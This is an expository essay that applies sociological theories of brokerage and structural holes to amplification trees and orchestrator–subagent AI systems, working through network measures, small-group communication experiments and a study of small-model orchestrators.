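# Structural holes and brokerage when a parent is the only link between subtasks

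## Trees of subquestions and the missing links between siblings

An amplification tree is a way to answer a question that is too big for any one worker. A worker, who may be a person or an AI model, receives the question, breaks it into smaller ones and hands those to other workers, each of whom may do the same. The worker who splits a question is the parent, the workers who answer the parts are its children, and two children of the same parent are siblings. Siblings do not communicate directly, so what one finds can reach another only if their parent passes it on.

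Sociologists have studied people in that position for decades. They call someone who is the only contact shared by two otherwise unconnected parties a broker, and the gap between those parties a structural hole. They have mostly studied what the broker gains. For a tree of subquestions, the question is how the position affects the final answer. This now matters in practice because AI systems in everyday use have the same structure.

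### Splitting a question

The idea comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project page from a non-profit research group, starts with a thought experiment. Someone has a computer and 15 minutes, which is enough time to look up some facts and do a few calculations but not to learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. This person then gets 100 assistants, copies of the same person, who also have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers come back at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If each assistant also gets 100 assistants, the tree holds 10,101 workers who do about 2,500 hours of thinking in total, with no worker thinking for more than 15 minutes.

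Factored cognition is Ought's name for any scheme like this, where workers who lack the big picture each contribute a small and mostly independent piece. It is attractive for alignment because the reasoning is visible. Ought (2018) explained in a talk that the usual way to train an AI system is to reward good results and let the decision-making develop unseen. If a system instead imitated recorded steps of human reasoning, any bad outcome would have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. Ought described this as far from a guarantee, but a much better place to start.

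Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* works through a small example, 351 × 5019. Each worker has a workspace that displays the question, any subquestions asked so far with their answers, and a space for the reply. The top worker asks one child for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks a second for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. It asks a third to add 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, and returns the result, 1,761,669. None of the three children is told that the parent is multiplying by 351. The third child has the first two children's answers only because the parent copied them into its question.

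A budget keeps the tree finite. The parent decides how much of its own budget each child may use, and whatever the child uses is subtracted from the parent's budget. With no limit, the result is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", an idealization by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that person would with the help of the same machine. This definition is deliberately circular, and expanding it gives an infinite tree of copies of one person. Nobody could build that tree, but it defines precisely what the finite trees approximate.

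In the plain version of the tree, a child sees only its own question and the answers to any subquestions it asks. A later variant, strong HCH, also allows follow-up questions and pointers, which are references that a worker can pass along without reading what they refer to. How much such trees can solve is unsettled. Ought points out that a tree with pointers can carry out any algorithm, so it fails on a problem only if workers with a few minutes each can't come up with the right program. The talk's example of a hard case is a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. An ordinary reader would have solved many easier problems by then and have a feel for the subject, but no single worker in the tree has read the first half of the book.

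### Why siblings stay apart

Siblings could easily communicate through a shared page that any worker can read and write. In its taxonomy, Ought prefers to avoid this because workers need to know what counts as doing the job well. If a worker's only effect is its reply, one sentence is enough: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." But if workers can also change data used in distant parts of the tree, an edit that helps the parent may disrupt another worker's calculation. The worker making the edit can't tell, because it has never seen the other worker's question. Ought says it is then less clear what the worker should do.

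This is a good argument for keeping the child's job simple, but the parent alone still has to judge whether one child's finding matters to another, and the rule includes no guidance on how to do that.

Isolation also keeps the record complete. If every workspace goes to a different person for 15 minutes, and only questions and answers pass between them, no private understanding can build up over time, and everything that shaped an answer is available to inspect. This matters for training because a learning algorithm can only imitate what the record contains. Isolation also saves work by making actions reusable. Ought planned to check, before showing a workspace to anyone, whether an earlier worker had dealt with an identical one, and to reuse that worker's action. If siblings talked, identical workspaces might call for different actions, depending on what each worker had heard.

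People who build AI agents mostly isolate them for more practical reasons. They call the parent the orchestrator and the child a subagent, and each has its own context, the text the model works from. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, separate contexts keep out material an agent does not need, let agents work in parallel, and allow each to specialize. Lecture slides from UT Austin add that a reviewer that did not choose an implementation can criticise it without contradicting its own earlier work. That would be a reason to separate agents even if communication used no resources. A security reviewer that has just read a colleague's praise of the design may look less hard for flaws in it.

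The drawback is that the tree can fail even when no worker has made a visible mistake. Ought's taxonomy warns that a failure may go unnoticed because each worker does something sensible given what it sees, but nobody sees the whole. The danger is slight in the multiplication example, because the first two products do not depend on each other. It is much greater when one sibling's answer should change another's.

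### Brokers and structural holes

The sociology of the person in the middle goes back at least to 1902, when Georg Simmel published *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group*. He argued that a third member changes a pair completely, while a fourth changes a group of three much less. The third member may mediate between the other two, arbitrate their dispute, or profit from their division. Simmel used the Latin term *tertius gaudens*, the third who benefits, for the last of these roles.

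Simmel's mediator closely resembles a parent reading reports. The mediator is a "central station" that takes in each side's angry claims and passes on only their objective content. This is useful for settling a strike. But mediation, Simmel wrote, "separates in the very act of uniting", and he noticed that it also weakens messages that should arrive at full strength. A recommendation that has passed through several people often has no effect, even when its factual content is intact.

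In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), Mark Granovetter defined a bridge as a tie that provides the only path between two points, and argued that among people a bridge is almost never a strong tie. If Ann is close to both Bob and Carol, then Bob and Carol will probably meet and have things in common, and they will feel some strain if they do not get on. So two strong ties with the third missing, which Granovetter called the "forbidden triad", should be rare. He cited an analysis of 651 sociograms, which are charts of who names whom as a contact. In 90% of them, triads with two mutual choices and a missing third appeared less often than expected by chance.

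An amplification tree consists almost entirely of parents tied to children who have no ties to each other. Granovetter measured the strength of a tie by time, emotion, confiding and mutual favours. Most of these mean little for a subagent, but the tie to its parent does take up all of its working time. Every link in the tree is also a bridge, so cutting any one disconnects part of the tree from the rest. Granovetter thought that in large networks of people a tie would rarely be the only path between two points. People have other friends who can pass on news, but a plain tree has no alternative paths.

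Ronald Burt then shifted attention from the tie to the gap. *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* quotes his description of a bridge as "a chasm spanned and the span itself", and his own argument was about the chasm. Burt (1992), in *Structural Holes*, studied competition in terms of these gaps and the opportunities they give anyone who can bridge them to obtain information and exert control. Burt (2000), in *The Network Structure of Social Capital*, explained where holes come from. People on either side may know about each other, but they are busy with their own activities and do not attend to anyone else's. News therefore circulates inside each group before it crosses over, and the broker hears it early, from sources that do not merely repeat each other. The broker also has a disproportionate say in whose interests prevail when the two sides come together.

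*Network Brokerage*, a review of 170 studies by Kwon, Rondi and colleagues (2020), gives the usual definition of brokerage, in which one actor has ties to two others who have no tie to each other. A parent fits this definition exactly for every pair of its children, so a parent with four children spans six structural holes.

The parent holds the same position as Burt's broker, but several things that usually come with that position are missing. Holes in an organization arise from habit and divided attention, and a shared lunch may be enough to close one, whereas the holes in a tree are designed and let no information through. The siblings can work without even being told that other siblings exist. The parent also has no career to advance. Burt's broker can negotiate for favourable terms and pass on accurate, ambiguous or distorted information to suit his own interests, while a parent that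 does its job serves only to produce a good answer to its own question. Findings about which managers get ahead are therefore weak evidence about trees. Findings about what people in the middle notice, misread or forget to pass on look more promising.

Kwon and colleagues left out studies of nonhuman networks and studies that relied on computer simulation, so the 170 studies they included are all about people in work or professional settings. They also distinguish brokers who keep their contacts apart from brokers who introduce them to each other, and a parent in a plain tree can only be the first kind. Only experiments on language models can settle whether findings about human brokers hold for a model that reads other models' reports.

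### A code review with a flaw in it

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives an example from code review. When a programmer submits a change, an orchestrator sends it to four subagents, which check it for security holes, test coverage, style and fit with the existing architecture. Each reports back, and the orchestrator writes a single review. Anthropic regards this as a good use of the pattern because the checks are distinct and each produces a clear output. The guide then describes a case in which the security subagent finds a flaw in authentication, the part of the program that establishes who a user is, that affects what the architecture subagent should have concluded.

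Suppose the change lets five services each check a user's login, where one central service used to do it for all of them. The security child reports that two of the five accept expired logins. The architecture child, which hasn't seen that finding, reports that the new design is tidy and removes a dependency. Both reports correctly answer the questions asked. But anyone who had the security report while judging the design would probably say that five copies of a login check are too many, and that the check should go back to one place. A parent that only combines the two reports will tell the programmer to fix two services and keep the design.

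To do better, the parent has to take several steps, any of which can go wrong. The security report must mention that the fault lies in a repeated check, and the parent must read it closely enough to notice. The parent must then realize that this bears on the architecture question, which it may have delegated precisely to avoid thinking about it. It can then revise the architecture verdict itself or ask again. In the orchestrator pattern, a subagent terminates once it returns its result, so asking again means starting a new child and including the security finding in its question, much as the top worker in the multiplication copied two products into a third.

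Anthropic concludes in a guide that the orchestrator "becomes an information bottleneck", and that critical details often get lost or summarized away after several handoffs through it. This is based on engineers' experience, and the guide gives no measurements. The conclusion also combines two complaints, the bottleneck and the lost details, that call for different remedies. The guide still recommends the orchestrator pattern as the starting point for most uses, so these drawbacks evidently don't rule it out.

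The parent may be a bottleneck in the strict sense. It can read and think about only so much, and with enough children, the login flaw ends up among reports that nobody has read properly. In that case, a parent with more capacity or fewer children should produce a better review. Or the parent may be part of a filter, where details are lost as information passes up and down. The security child writes "two services accept expired logins" but leaves out that all five carry their own copy of the check, and more capacity in the parent won't recover that detail. Fuller reports or a direct line between the siblings might help.

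The third possibility is that the parent usefully integrates its children's work. It is the only worker that has both reports, so only it is in a position to see that the flaw and the design are a single problem. If parents reliably notice such connections, linking the siblings would gain little and might make the security child less independent. All three descriptions could be true of the same parent at different moments in the same review.

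## Measuring how much depends on the parent

Three popular measures of a position like the parent's in a network are effective size, constraint and betweenness. They often agree in networks of people but not in a tree, and the reason they disagree there also weakens much of the evidence about human brokers.

### Effective size and constraint

Burt's effective size is the number of contacts a person has minus the average number of ties each contact has to the others. The subtraction is based on the assumption that two contacts who talk to each other will mostly supply the same news. When ties are recorded only as present or absent, the software documentation *measure_holes* gives the shortcut n − 2t/n, where n is the number of contacts and t is the number of ties among them. The parent in the code review has four children with no ties among them, so its effective size is 4. If all four could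 talk to each other, there would be six ties, and the effective size would drop to 4 − 12/4 = 1.

Constraint runs in the opposite direction, so a high score means few structural holes. It is built from shares of interaction: p_ij is the share of person i's interaction that goes to contact j. The constraint on i, as the network software igraph computes it, is

C_i = Σ_j (p_ij + Σ_q p_iq p_qj)²

The bracket measures how much of i's interaction leads to j, either directly or through someone else. The direct part is p_ij. For each other contact q, the inner sum adds the share of i's interaction that goes to q times the share of q's interaction that goes to j. Squaring makes heavy dependence on one contact count for more than the same amount spread over several.

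Suppose the parent deals equally with its four children, so each share is 1/4. With no ties among the children, the inner sum is zero and each child contributes (1/4)², so the parent's constraint is 0.25. If the children all talk to each other, and each divides its interaction equally between the parent and its three siblings, each child contributes (1/4 + 3 × 1/4 × 1/4)², or about 0.19, and the parent's constraint rises to 0.77. Without sibling ties, a leaf (a node at the bottom of the tree) deals only with its parent, so its single share is 1 and its constraint is also 1.

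Martin Everett and Stephen Borgatti showed in *Unpacking Burt's constraint measure* (2020) that a person's constraint can be higher than it is when all their contacts know each other. According to the summary of this result in *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning*, constraint is highest when the person has a "shadow ego", a contact who has ties to all their other contacts. For a parent with ten children, constraint is 0.36 if all the children talk to each other, but 0.41 if one child talks to the other nine and those nine don't talk among themselves. This makes some sense, since a child in touch with all its siblings could take over the parent's job.

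### A tree with thirteen nodes

Both measures use only a node and its immediate surroundings, whereas betweenness depends on the whole network. For each pair of other nodes, it calculates the fraction of the shortest paths between them that run through the node, then adds up these fractions. Burt (2015) describes the result as a count of the structural holes to which a person has exclusive access. A tree has only one path between any two nodes, so each pair counts as either 1 or 0, and the total is the number of pairs that would lose contact if the node disappeared.

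A tree whose root has three children, each with three children of its own, has 13 nodes. The 12 nodes other than the root form 66 pairs. Removing the root leaves three separate branches of four nodes each. Any two branches have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs between them, so the removal disconnects 3 × 16 = 48 of the 66 pairs.

Removing one of the middle nodes isolates its three children and leaves the other nine nodes connected. This disconnects 30 pairs, 3 among the children and 27 between the children and the other nine nodes. Removing a leaf disconnects no pairs.

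| Node | Contacts | Effective size | Constraint | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 48 |
| Middle node | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 30 |
| Leaf | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The root has by far the highest betweenness, but a middle node is better placed by constraint. The two measures don't usually disagree like this in examples about people. Burt compared Robert, who connects three groups, with James, who has the same number of ties but mostly within one group. Robert did better on both constraint (14.8 against 30.9, both multiplied by 100) and betweenness (47.0 against 5.2).

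The clash arises because no two neighbours of a node in a tree are tied to each other, as such a tie would close a loop. The inner sum in the formula is therefore always zero. If a node deals equally with its n contacts, its constraint is n × (1/n)², or 1/n. The root and a middle node score differently only because the root has three contacts, while a middle node has four: a parent and three children.

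The mismatch gets worse as the tree grows. In Ought's tree of 10,101 workers, the top worker has 100 contacts and a constraint of 0.0100, and each of its assistants has 101 contacts and a constraint of 0.0099. Removing the top worker would disconnect 99% of the pairs of remaining workers, while removing one assistant would disconnect 2%.

Switching to another local measure doesn't help. *Collaboration for the Bioeconomy* (2026), a study of innovation in Sweden, follows Everett and Borgatti in replacing constraint with two-step betweenness, which counts only pairs of nodes two steps apart. There are good statistical reasons for this, including that constraint is undefined for an organization with no partners. But in the 13-node tree, two-step betweenness gives 3 for the root and 6 for a middle node, so it still ranks the middle nodes above the root. *Bridging, brokerage and betweenness* (Everett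 and Valente, 2016) mentions a measure that scores each tie by how far apart its two ends would be without it, but this gives every node in a tree the same score.

*Let There Be Claws* (2026) analyzes the network of AI agents that post and comment on the site Moltbook. It uses betweenness rather than constraint, partly because the comment network was so sparse that constraint would distinguish poorly between agents. Sparsity is also a concern for a tree, which is as sparse as a connected network can be.

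Betweenness is the better measure for a tree, but it counts every pair equally, even pairs with no information to exchange, such as the workers who found the first two products in the multiplication example. The figure of 48 is therefore the number of pairs that would depend on the root if they needed to communicate, and how many do need to depends on the question being answered. Betweenness also leaves out pairs that include the node itself, which is a drawback for a tree because its purpose is to bring an answer to the root.

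Everett and Valente's measure reflects the parent's actual work somewhat more closely. It counts the pairs of nodes whose shortest path uses each of a node's links, then averages those counts. A link between the root and a child has four nodes on one side and nine on the other, so 36 pairs use it. A link to a leaf is used by 12. The average is 36 for the root and 18 for a middle node. Both have three reports to read, but each report to the root has to cover the work of four workers, while a leaf's report covers the work of one.

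### What constraint measures among people

In *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* (*Strategy Science*, March 2026), John Chandler Johnson and Amir Sasson tested constraint in an office, where many of a person's contacts know each other, unlike in a tree. They concluded that even there, constraint mostly measures how many contacts someone has and how evenly that person's interaction is spread among them.

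Their argument starts from the formula. Multiplying out the square gives three parts, which Burt had already separated in 1998:

- The size part is the sum of the squared shares. Economists call this a Herfindahl index and use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It takes no account of ties among the contacts.
- The density part grows when a person's strongest ties are to contacts who have strong ties to each other.
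- The hierarchy part grows when the contacts concentrate their own ties on one central contact.

For the parent whose four children all talk to each other, the three parts of the score are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.14. About two thirds of the score comes from ties among the children, which seems to be what Burt wanted. Johnson and Sasson split the formula further into seven terms to separate the number of contacts from the evenness of the ties and to distinguish several patterns of ties among contacts.

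Researchers usually calculate constraint for everyone in a network and check whether people with low scores do better, rather than comparing one person before and after their contacts meet. If the scores differ mainly because some people have more contacts, a result about constraint is really a result about the number of contacts, even though the formula includes other things.

Johnson and Sasson simulated 84,080 networks of 5 to 400 nodes. Like many real social networks, these had short paths between nodes and a few nodes with far more ties than the rest. They computed constraint for every node, about 17 million in total, and measured how much each term contributed to its variance within each network. In networks of more than 100 nodes where all ties were equally strong, the number of contacts alone accounted for about 110% of the variance. A share can exceed 100% when other terms change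 in the opposite direction. Someone with more contacts has a lower size term, but also more room for ties among those contacts, which raise the score. Where ties varied in strength, evenness mattered too, but ties among contacts still added very little.

The results are less clear-cut for small networks, which is relevant because many trees of AI agents are small. Below about 70 nodes, ties among contacts did contribute to the variance in constraint, but they also tended to offset the part due to size, which roughly cancelled their contribution. Johnson and Sasson found the same pattern in an example that Burt had used for years, in which a person replaces three contacts with three new ones and constraint falls from 0.33 to 0.20. Across all the nodes in either the earlier or the later network, the differences in constraint came from the number and balance of contacts, even though the change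 in that one person's constraint persuasively illustrates what the measure is meant to capture.

Johnson and Sasson then reanalysed data behind two published findings. The first was Burt's 2008 finding that American industries with high constraint in their buying and selling earn lower profit margins. They reproduced it using 632 yearly observations of manufacturing industries. In this study the formula also weighted each trading partner by how far a few firms dominated its industry, a factor that most research sets to 1. The weighted Herfindahl index accounted for 81% of the variance in constraint, and when they entered it separately from the rest of the score, only the index predicted margins. Burt had excluded small transactions. When Johnson and Sasson put them back, constraint no longer predicted margins. However, this fuller network gave Burt's theory some support once they separated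 all seven terms. Ties among an industry's partners were associated with lower margins, as he would expect, although the result for another structural term went against his theory.

The second reanalysis used 5,540 yearly observations of investment banks between 1979 and 2001. Banks with low constraint had a larger share of the market in public securities offerings, as earlier work had found. But the correlation between constraint and the plain Herfindahl index was 0.992, so the two were almost the same variable. After Johnson and Sasson subtracted the index from constraint, the remainder was associated with a larger market share, the reverse of what the theory predicts. They acknowledge that this remainder may itself be a noisy reflection of how many partners a bank has.

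Johnson and Sasson question whether constraint can test Burt's theory of structural holes, but take no position on whether the theory is right. Burt always meant constraint to combine the number of contacts with the ties among them, so a study using constraint alone can't tell whether people benefit from gaps between their contacts or simply from having more contacts. Much of the work on managers' pay and promotion has this limitation. Several studies also found that people who prefer to deal with the same partner for many activities have high constraint. If constraint is read as a count of contacts, that finding is nearly circular, since people who prefer few contacts would be expected to have few.

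It is less certain how widely the criticism applies, because the networks in the main test are synthetic and the two reanalyses concern industries and banks, not individual employees. Researchers would have to redo the studies of managers to know how much of each result holds, and Johnson and Sasson have put a tool online for this. They also warn that other network measures correlate closely with the number of contacts, and advise researchers to control for that number directly. Studies that record what brokers learn and pass on are less affected, because they don't have to infer it from a score.

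In a tree, a parent's number of contacts depends mostly on how many subquestions it asked, and splitting a question into more pieces doesn't necessarily give a better answer. The parent's constraint score would improve with every extra child, even if the parent had no time to read the extra reports.

The formula could still at least help an engineer spot a parent that relies heavily on a single report. If 70% of what a parent reads comes from one child and 10% from each of three others, its constraint is 0.52, about the same as for a parent that reads equally from two children.

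### Liaisons, representatives and gatekeepers

A single score also hides the fact that nodes at different levels do different jobs. Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez proposed a classification of brokers in 1989 that helps with this. Carter Butts gives the formal version in *brokerage*, the documentation for a piece of network software. It adds direction to the usual definition of a broker: one tie runs from a to the broker and another from the broker to b, but none from a to b. The role then depends on which groups the three belong to:

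- A liaison connects two different groups and belongs to neither.
- A representative carries something from its own group to an outsider.
- A gatekeeper carries something from an outsider into its own group.
- A coordinator connects two members of its own group.
- An itinerant broker connects two members of a group it doesn't belong to.

If each child of the root in the 13-node tree forms a group with its own children, and the root is a group by itself, then the root is a liaison whenever it takes a finding from one subtree to another. A middle node is a representative when it reports its children's findings to the root, a gatekeeper when it turns the root's instructions into questions for its children, and a coordinator when it passes one child's finding to another. If each direction is counted separately, the root has 6 chances to act as a broker, all as a liaison. Each middle node has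 12: 3 as a representative, 3 as a gatekeeper and 6 as a coordinator.

The roles are most useful for following a single finding. Suppose the security and architecture children in the code review had subagents of their own, and one on the security side found the login flaw. To reach a subagent on the architecture side, the finding has to pass through the security child as a representative, the root as a liaison and the architecture child as a gatekeeper, and it can get lost at any of them. *A Weighted and Normalized Gould–Fernandez brokerage measure* (Zádor, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard count as a form of betweenness restricted to two-step paths, so it would record three separate acts of brokerage rather than the whole route.

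The William T. Grant Foundation, which funds social research, conjectures that people who bring research to practitioners are suited to different tasks depending on their role. Gatekeepers may find it easiest to filter information, because they come from the same setting as the recipient and can judge what is worth passing on. Liaisons may find it easiest to synthesise. Only part of this applies to a tree. A middle node has information about what its children are working on, because it wrote their questions. But if the same model runs every node, the root can interpret each group's language as well as any insider, so a gatekeeper loses some of its advantage.

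The labels also depend on how the analyst draws the groups. Robert Hanneman and Mark Riddle warn in LibreTexts' *Brokerage* that any division into groups, even a random one, will produce brokerage roles. If the groups in the 13-node tree were its three levels, the root would become an itinerant broker and a middle node reporting upward would become a liaison, even though every node would still pass on the same messages.

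## How much a parent can read and combine

A parent has a limited budget, just as its children do. Suppose the parent is a person who has 15 minutes, as in Ought's thought experiment, and reads 250 words a minute. The parent can read at most 3,750 words, which is enough for seven 500-word reports with a minute left over. If the parent asks twenty subquestions, the reports come to 10,000 words and would take 40 minutes to read.

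### Adding nodes to do the reading

The obvious remedy is to add a layer of three combining nodes between the parent and the twenty children. Two nodes read seven reports each, and the third reads six. Each node sends up a 500-word summary. The parent now reads 1,500 words in six minutes and has nine minutes left to think.

The extra layer solves the reading problem, but it also changes which reports are read together. Twenty reports form 190 pairs. Two of the combining nodes read seven reports each, which gives 21 pairs per node, and the third reads six, which gives 15, so together they cover 57 pairs in full. The parent sees the other 133 pairs only through summaries that give each report 70 or 80 words. If the login flaw turns up in one group and the verdict on the architecture in another, the parent can connect them only if both summaries happen to keep the right detail.

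The parent also has to form the groups before any report exists, so it has to guess which reports will affect each other. If it groups them at random, two related reports have a 30% chance of reaching the same combining node. A parent that groups subjects it expects to be related, such as security and architecture, will do better.

The parent could ask for shorter reports instead. Twenty reports of 175 words take the same 14 minutes to read as seven of 500, and one reader then sees all 190 pairs. Each child would compress its own material, which it knows better than a combining node does. But it knows nothing about its siblings' work, so it can't tell which minor details they need.

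These figures are optimistic because they assume nodes spend almost all their time reading. A combining node that reads for 14 minutes has one minute left to compare 21 pairs of reports and write 500 words. If each node spends half its time thinking and writing, it can read only three reports. Twenty reports then need seven combining nodes, and three more to combine their outputs before anything reaches the parent. A single node reads both full reports for only 19 of the 190 pairs.

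Writing questions also takes time. At 40 words a minute, a person needs the whole 15 minutes to type twenty questions of 30 words each. The extra layer reduces this time because the parent can write three broad questions and leave the combining nodes to write the rest, but the parent then has less control over what they ask.

An AI model can read 10,000 words in seconds, so the exact numbers apply only to people. But the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of reports, and 40 children would produce 780 pairs. Even if every report fits in its context, a model still has to identify which pairs matter.

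### Groups that worked through one person

Around 1950, psychologists at MIT ran experiments in which one member of a group did roughly what a parent does. Alex Bavelas had asked whether different communication patterns, all adequate for a task, would lead to equally good work. Leavitt (1949) tested this with twenty groups of five undergraduates in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*.

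Each member received a card with five of six possible symbols. Only one symbol appeared on all five cards, and everyone in the group had to identify it. The members sat around a table with partitions between them and passed notes through slots, some of which Leavitt had blocked. In the wheel, four members could write only to the fifth, like four children with one parent. In the circle, each member could write to two neighbours. The chain was a circle with one link missing, and the Y was a chain with a fork at one end. Five groups worked in each pattern, and each group solved 15 problems.

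Leavitt had calculated that any pattern needs at least eight messages, four to bring the information together and four to send out the answer. He had also calculated that the circle should be fastest if everyone worked at the same speed, because its members could swap notes simultaneously. The table gives averages for the five groups in each pattern, and the first two columns use each group's best correct trial.

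| Pattern | Fastest trial (seconds) | Fewest messages | Errors in 15 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 50.4 | 19.6 | 16.6 |
| Chain | 53.2 | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| Y | 35.4 | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| Wheel | 32.0 | 8.0 | 9.8 |

The wheel was quicker than the circle, and all five wheel groups managed the minimum of eight messages. By the fourth or fifth problem, they had usually settled into a routine in which the other members wrote to the central member and waited. The central member sent about 103 messages over the session, and the others sent 26 to 30 each. Leavitt warned that writing and passing notes took so much of the time that the experiment was a poor test of speed, although the difference between the fastest wheel and circle trials was statistically significant.

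The central member's job was easy, however, since it only meant reading four short notes and picking out a symbol. One wheel group still went wrong, because its central member misunderstood the notes despite having plenty of spare capacity to read them. Many students had realized that they could name the one symbol missing from their card instead of listing the five they had. This shortens the message without losing information, as long as the reader knows the convention. The central member of that group didn't, and so mistook the incoming notes for answers and passed them on to everyone else. The group apparently made 34 of the five wheel groups' 49 errors, though it recovered after a few problems.

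Later experiments suggested that the wheel's advantage was temporary. *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* (Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon, 1955) concluded that groups with and without restrictions on who could talk to whom became equally fast once they had found an efficient routine, according to *A Simulation Study of One and Two Level Hierarchical Communication Networks* (Shane, 1976). Shane also describes a 1968 experiment by Burgess that continued for hundreds of problems, compared with 15 in Leavitt's. Wheels and circles reached a similar steady speed, the wheels after 200 to 300 problems and the circles after 500 to 600.

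In an amplification tree, the designer fixes the routine before work begins, and every child knows where to send its report. The tree therefore has the wheel's advantage of quick organization from the start. But organizing quickly doesn't show that one reader is good at combining what the others know.

Marvin Shaw reviewed the field in 1964 and concluded that centralized groups tend to do better on simple tasks, such as matching symbols, while decentralized groups tend to do better on complex ones. He attributed this to saturation, meaning that on a complex task the central member has more messages to handle and more thinking to do than one person can manage. Saturation corresponds to the parent's reading budget, but it also includes the thinking the task requires.

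A pilot study by Crino, White and Porfert, in *Simulation*, fits this account. Groups made business decisions in a computer simulation, mostly by telephone from separate offices, and the chain outperformed the wheel. A chain is still a tree, but in a chain of five, the members on either side of the centre can act as combining nodes. They merge what they hear with what they know, so the centre gets two messages instead of four. The chain was slower than the wheel in Leavitt's symbol task, but the extra layer may have been worthwhile for business decisions.

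These experiments don't support firm conclusions. Shaw himself found in 1954 that circles were somewhat faster than wheels in groups of four. Shane says that Shaw's saturation index did not explain the differences between networks satisfactorily, and quotes a complaint in a 1969 review that nearly every generalization in the field had at least one study against it. Overload at the centre is a plausible reason for centralized groups to do worse on hard tasks, but these studies don't show how many reports are too many.

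### A small model as the parent

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models in a similar arrangement. An orchestrator had three subagents: one searched the web, one wrote and ran Python code, and one opened files. The subagents couldn't communicate with each other. At each step, the orchestrator received its original plan and a compact record of its requests and the responses, rather than a full transcript.

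All the models came from the Qwen3 family and ranged in size from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The researchers could also turn reasoning on or off for the orchestrator and the subagents separately. A model with reasoning on writes out its thinking before it acts.

They varied the sizes on GAIA, a benchmark that tests AI assistants on questions that often require several steps of searching or reading files. The table gives the percentage of the 165 questions each system answered correctly.

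| Orchestrator | 1.7B subagents | 8B subagents | 32B subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no model reasons | 7.9 | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| 8B, only the orchestrator reasons | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.6 |
| 32B, all models reason | 22.4 | 21.2 | 23.6 |

With a reasoning 8B orchestrator, the three scores correspond to 38, 38 and 39 correct answers. Making the subagents nearly nineteen times larger added one correct answer, while turning on the orchestrator's reasoning added between 17 and 25. Żywot and colleagues conclude that these systems are "planner-limited".

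That is a better description than saying the parent was too small. When every model reasoned and the subagents had 8 billion parameters, the 8B orchestrator scored 24.8 and the 32B orchestrator scored 21.2. The gap is six questions and may be luck, but it hardly suggests that the system needed a bigger parent. Letting the parent think before delegating made much more difference than its size.

The parent also had few reports to combine. Averaged over the benchmarks, reasoning cut the 8B orchestrator's subagent calls from 2.7 to 1.1 per question, so it often had only one report to read. One GAIA question asked what a character replies in a video clip. Without reasoning, the orchestrator called a nonexistent video tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With reasoning, it identified that the tool was missing and found the line with a single web search. The orchestrator was limited by how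 well it chose what to request, and the study provides little evidence about a parent with twenty reports to combine.

On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, reasoning raised the system's score from 20 to 55. The reasoning orchestrator made no calls to subagents on these problems and did better by solving them itself.

The subagents' jobs were also fairly easy. Each subagent handled one request at a time and relied heavily on a search engine or the Python interpreter. The jobs mattered, since GAIA scores fell from 23.0 to 13.3 without the web searcher and to 16.4 without the file reader, but a 1.7B model was apparently good enough to do them. The subagents' size would probably matter much more if they had to judge a software design.

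Żywot and colleagues removed the compact record and tested the system again, which gives some evidence of what compression loses. The score fell slightly on GAIA, to 21.8, and a lot on AIME, to 36.7. But it rose from 14 to 18 on MuSiQue, where each question requires facts from several documents. The record may have sometimes dropped the detail that connected one document to another, but the gain is only eight questions out of 200 and could easily be due to chance.

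These are weak models by current standards, and Żywot and colleagues caution that other model families may behave differently. Their best setup answered about three quarters of GAIA questions incorrectly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, every version of the multi-agent system scored between 2 and 4.5%, too low to distinguish good arrangements from bad ones. A stronger orchestrator should rarely call a missing tool 15 times, so the planning errors that dominated here should become less common. People will then give it harder questions, with more children and longer reports, and the parent's ability to read and combine those reports may become the limit.

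The narrower finding that better children make up for only a little of a parent's bad planning seems more likely to hold for strong models. Without reasoning, replacing the smallest subagents with the largest raised the number of correct answers from 13 to 22. Adding reasoning to the orchestrator while keeping the smallest subagents raised it to 38.

### Can the parent delegate its own job?

If planning is the limit, the parent could try to delegate the planning too. Alignment researchers disagree about whether this would work even in HCH, where the number of nodes is unlimited.

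The sceptics argue that large bureaucracies go wrong even when most of their staff mean well and plenty of information flows upward. A government intelligence service, like a tree of subtasks, exists to help a few people at the top make decisions, and the sceptics don't think it works any better than other bureaucracies. They blame a shortage of good ways to split new problems into parts that separate workers can handle, and adding workers doesn't make the splitting any easier.

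They add that a parent who doesn't know a field can't distinguish a real expert's report from an impressive fake. It could ask another child which report to trust, but it would then have to judge that child's answer without knowing the field. And if the top question leaves out something the parent wanted, no node below can put it back. The parent may never find out, because the tree looks the same from the top whether or not an important question is missing.

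The defenders reply that before splitting a difficult question, a careful parent would pass the whole question to several teams and let them propose different approaches and criticize each other's work, somewhat as scientists do. Nodes could ask what an ambiguous question means. In an unlimited tree, more than 99% of the effort could go into checks like these. The defenders also reject the comparison with bureaucracies, whose members have different values and have to pay for every check. A cautious parent that still couldn't find the answer might at least admit it.

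The sceptics see this as a growing list of things the parent has to remember to do, with no guarantee that it is complete. The defenders agree that nobody can write the full list, and say this is why the scheme includes a capable person.

In the example of the twenty reports, 133 pairs are compared only through summaries, but the parent can have every pair read in full. It can divide the reports into seven groups, six of three and one of two, and create a new node for every two groups, which takes 21 nodes. Each node reads at most six reports, which takes 12 minutes, and for each of the 190 pairs, at least one node reads both reports in full. The parent can copy the reports into its questions without reading them. If each node describes any important connection in 100 words or fewer, the parent can read all the replies in about eight minutes.

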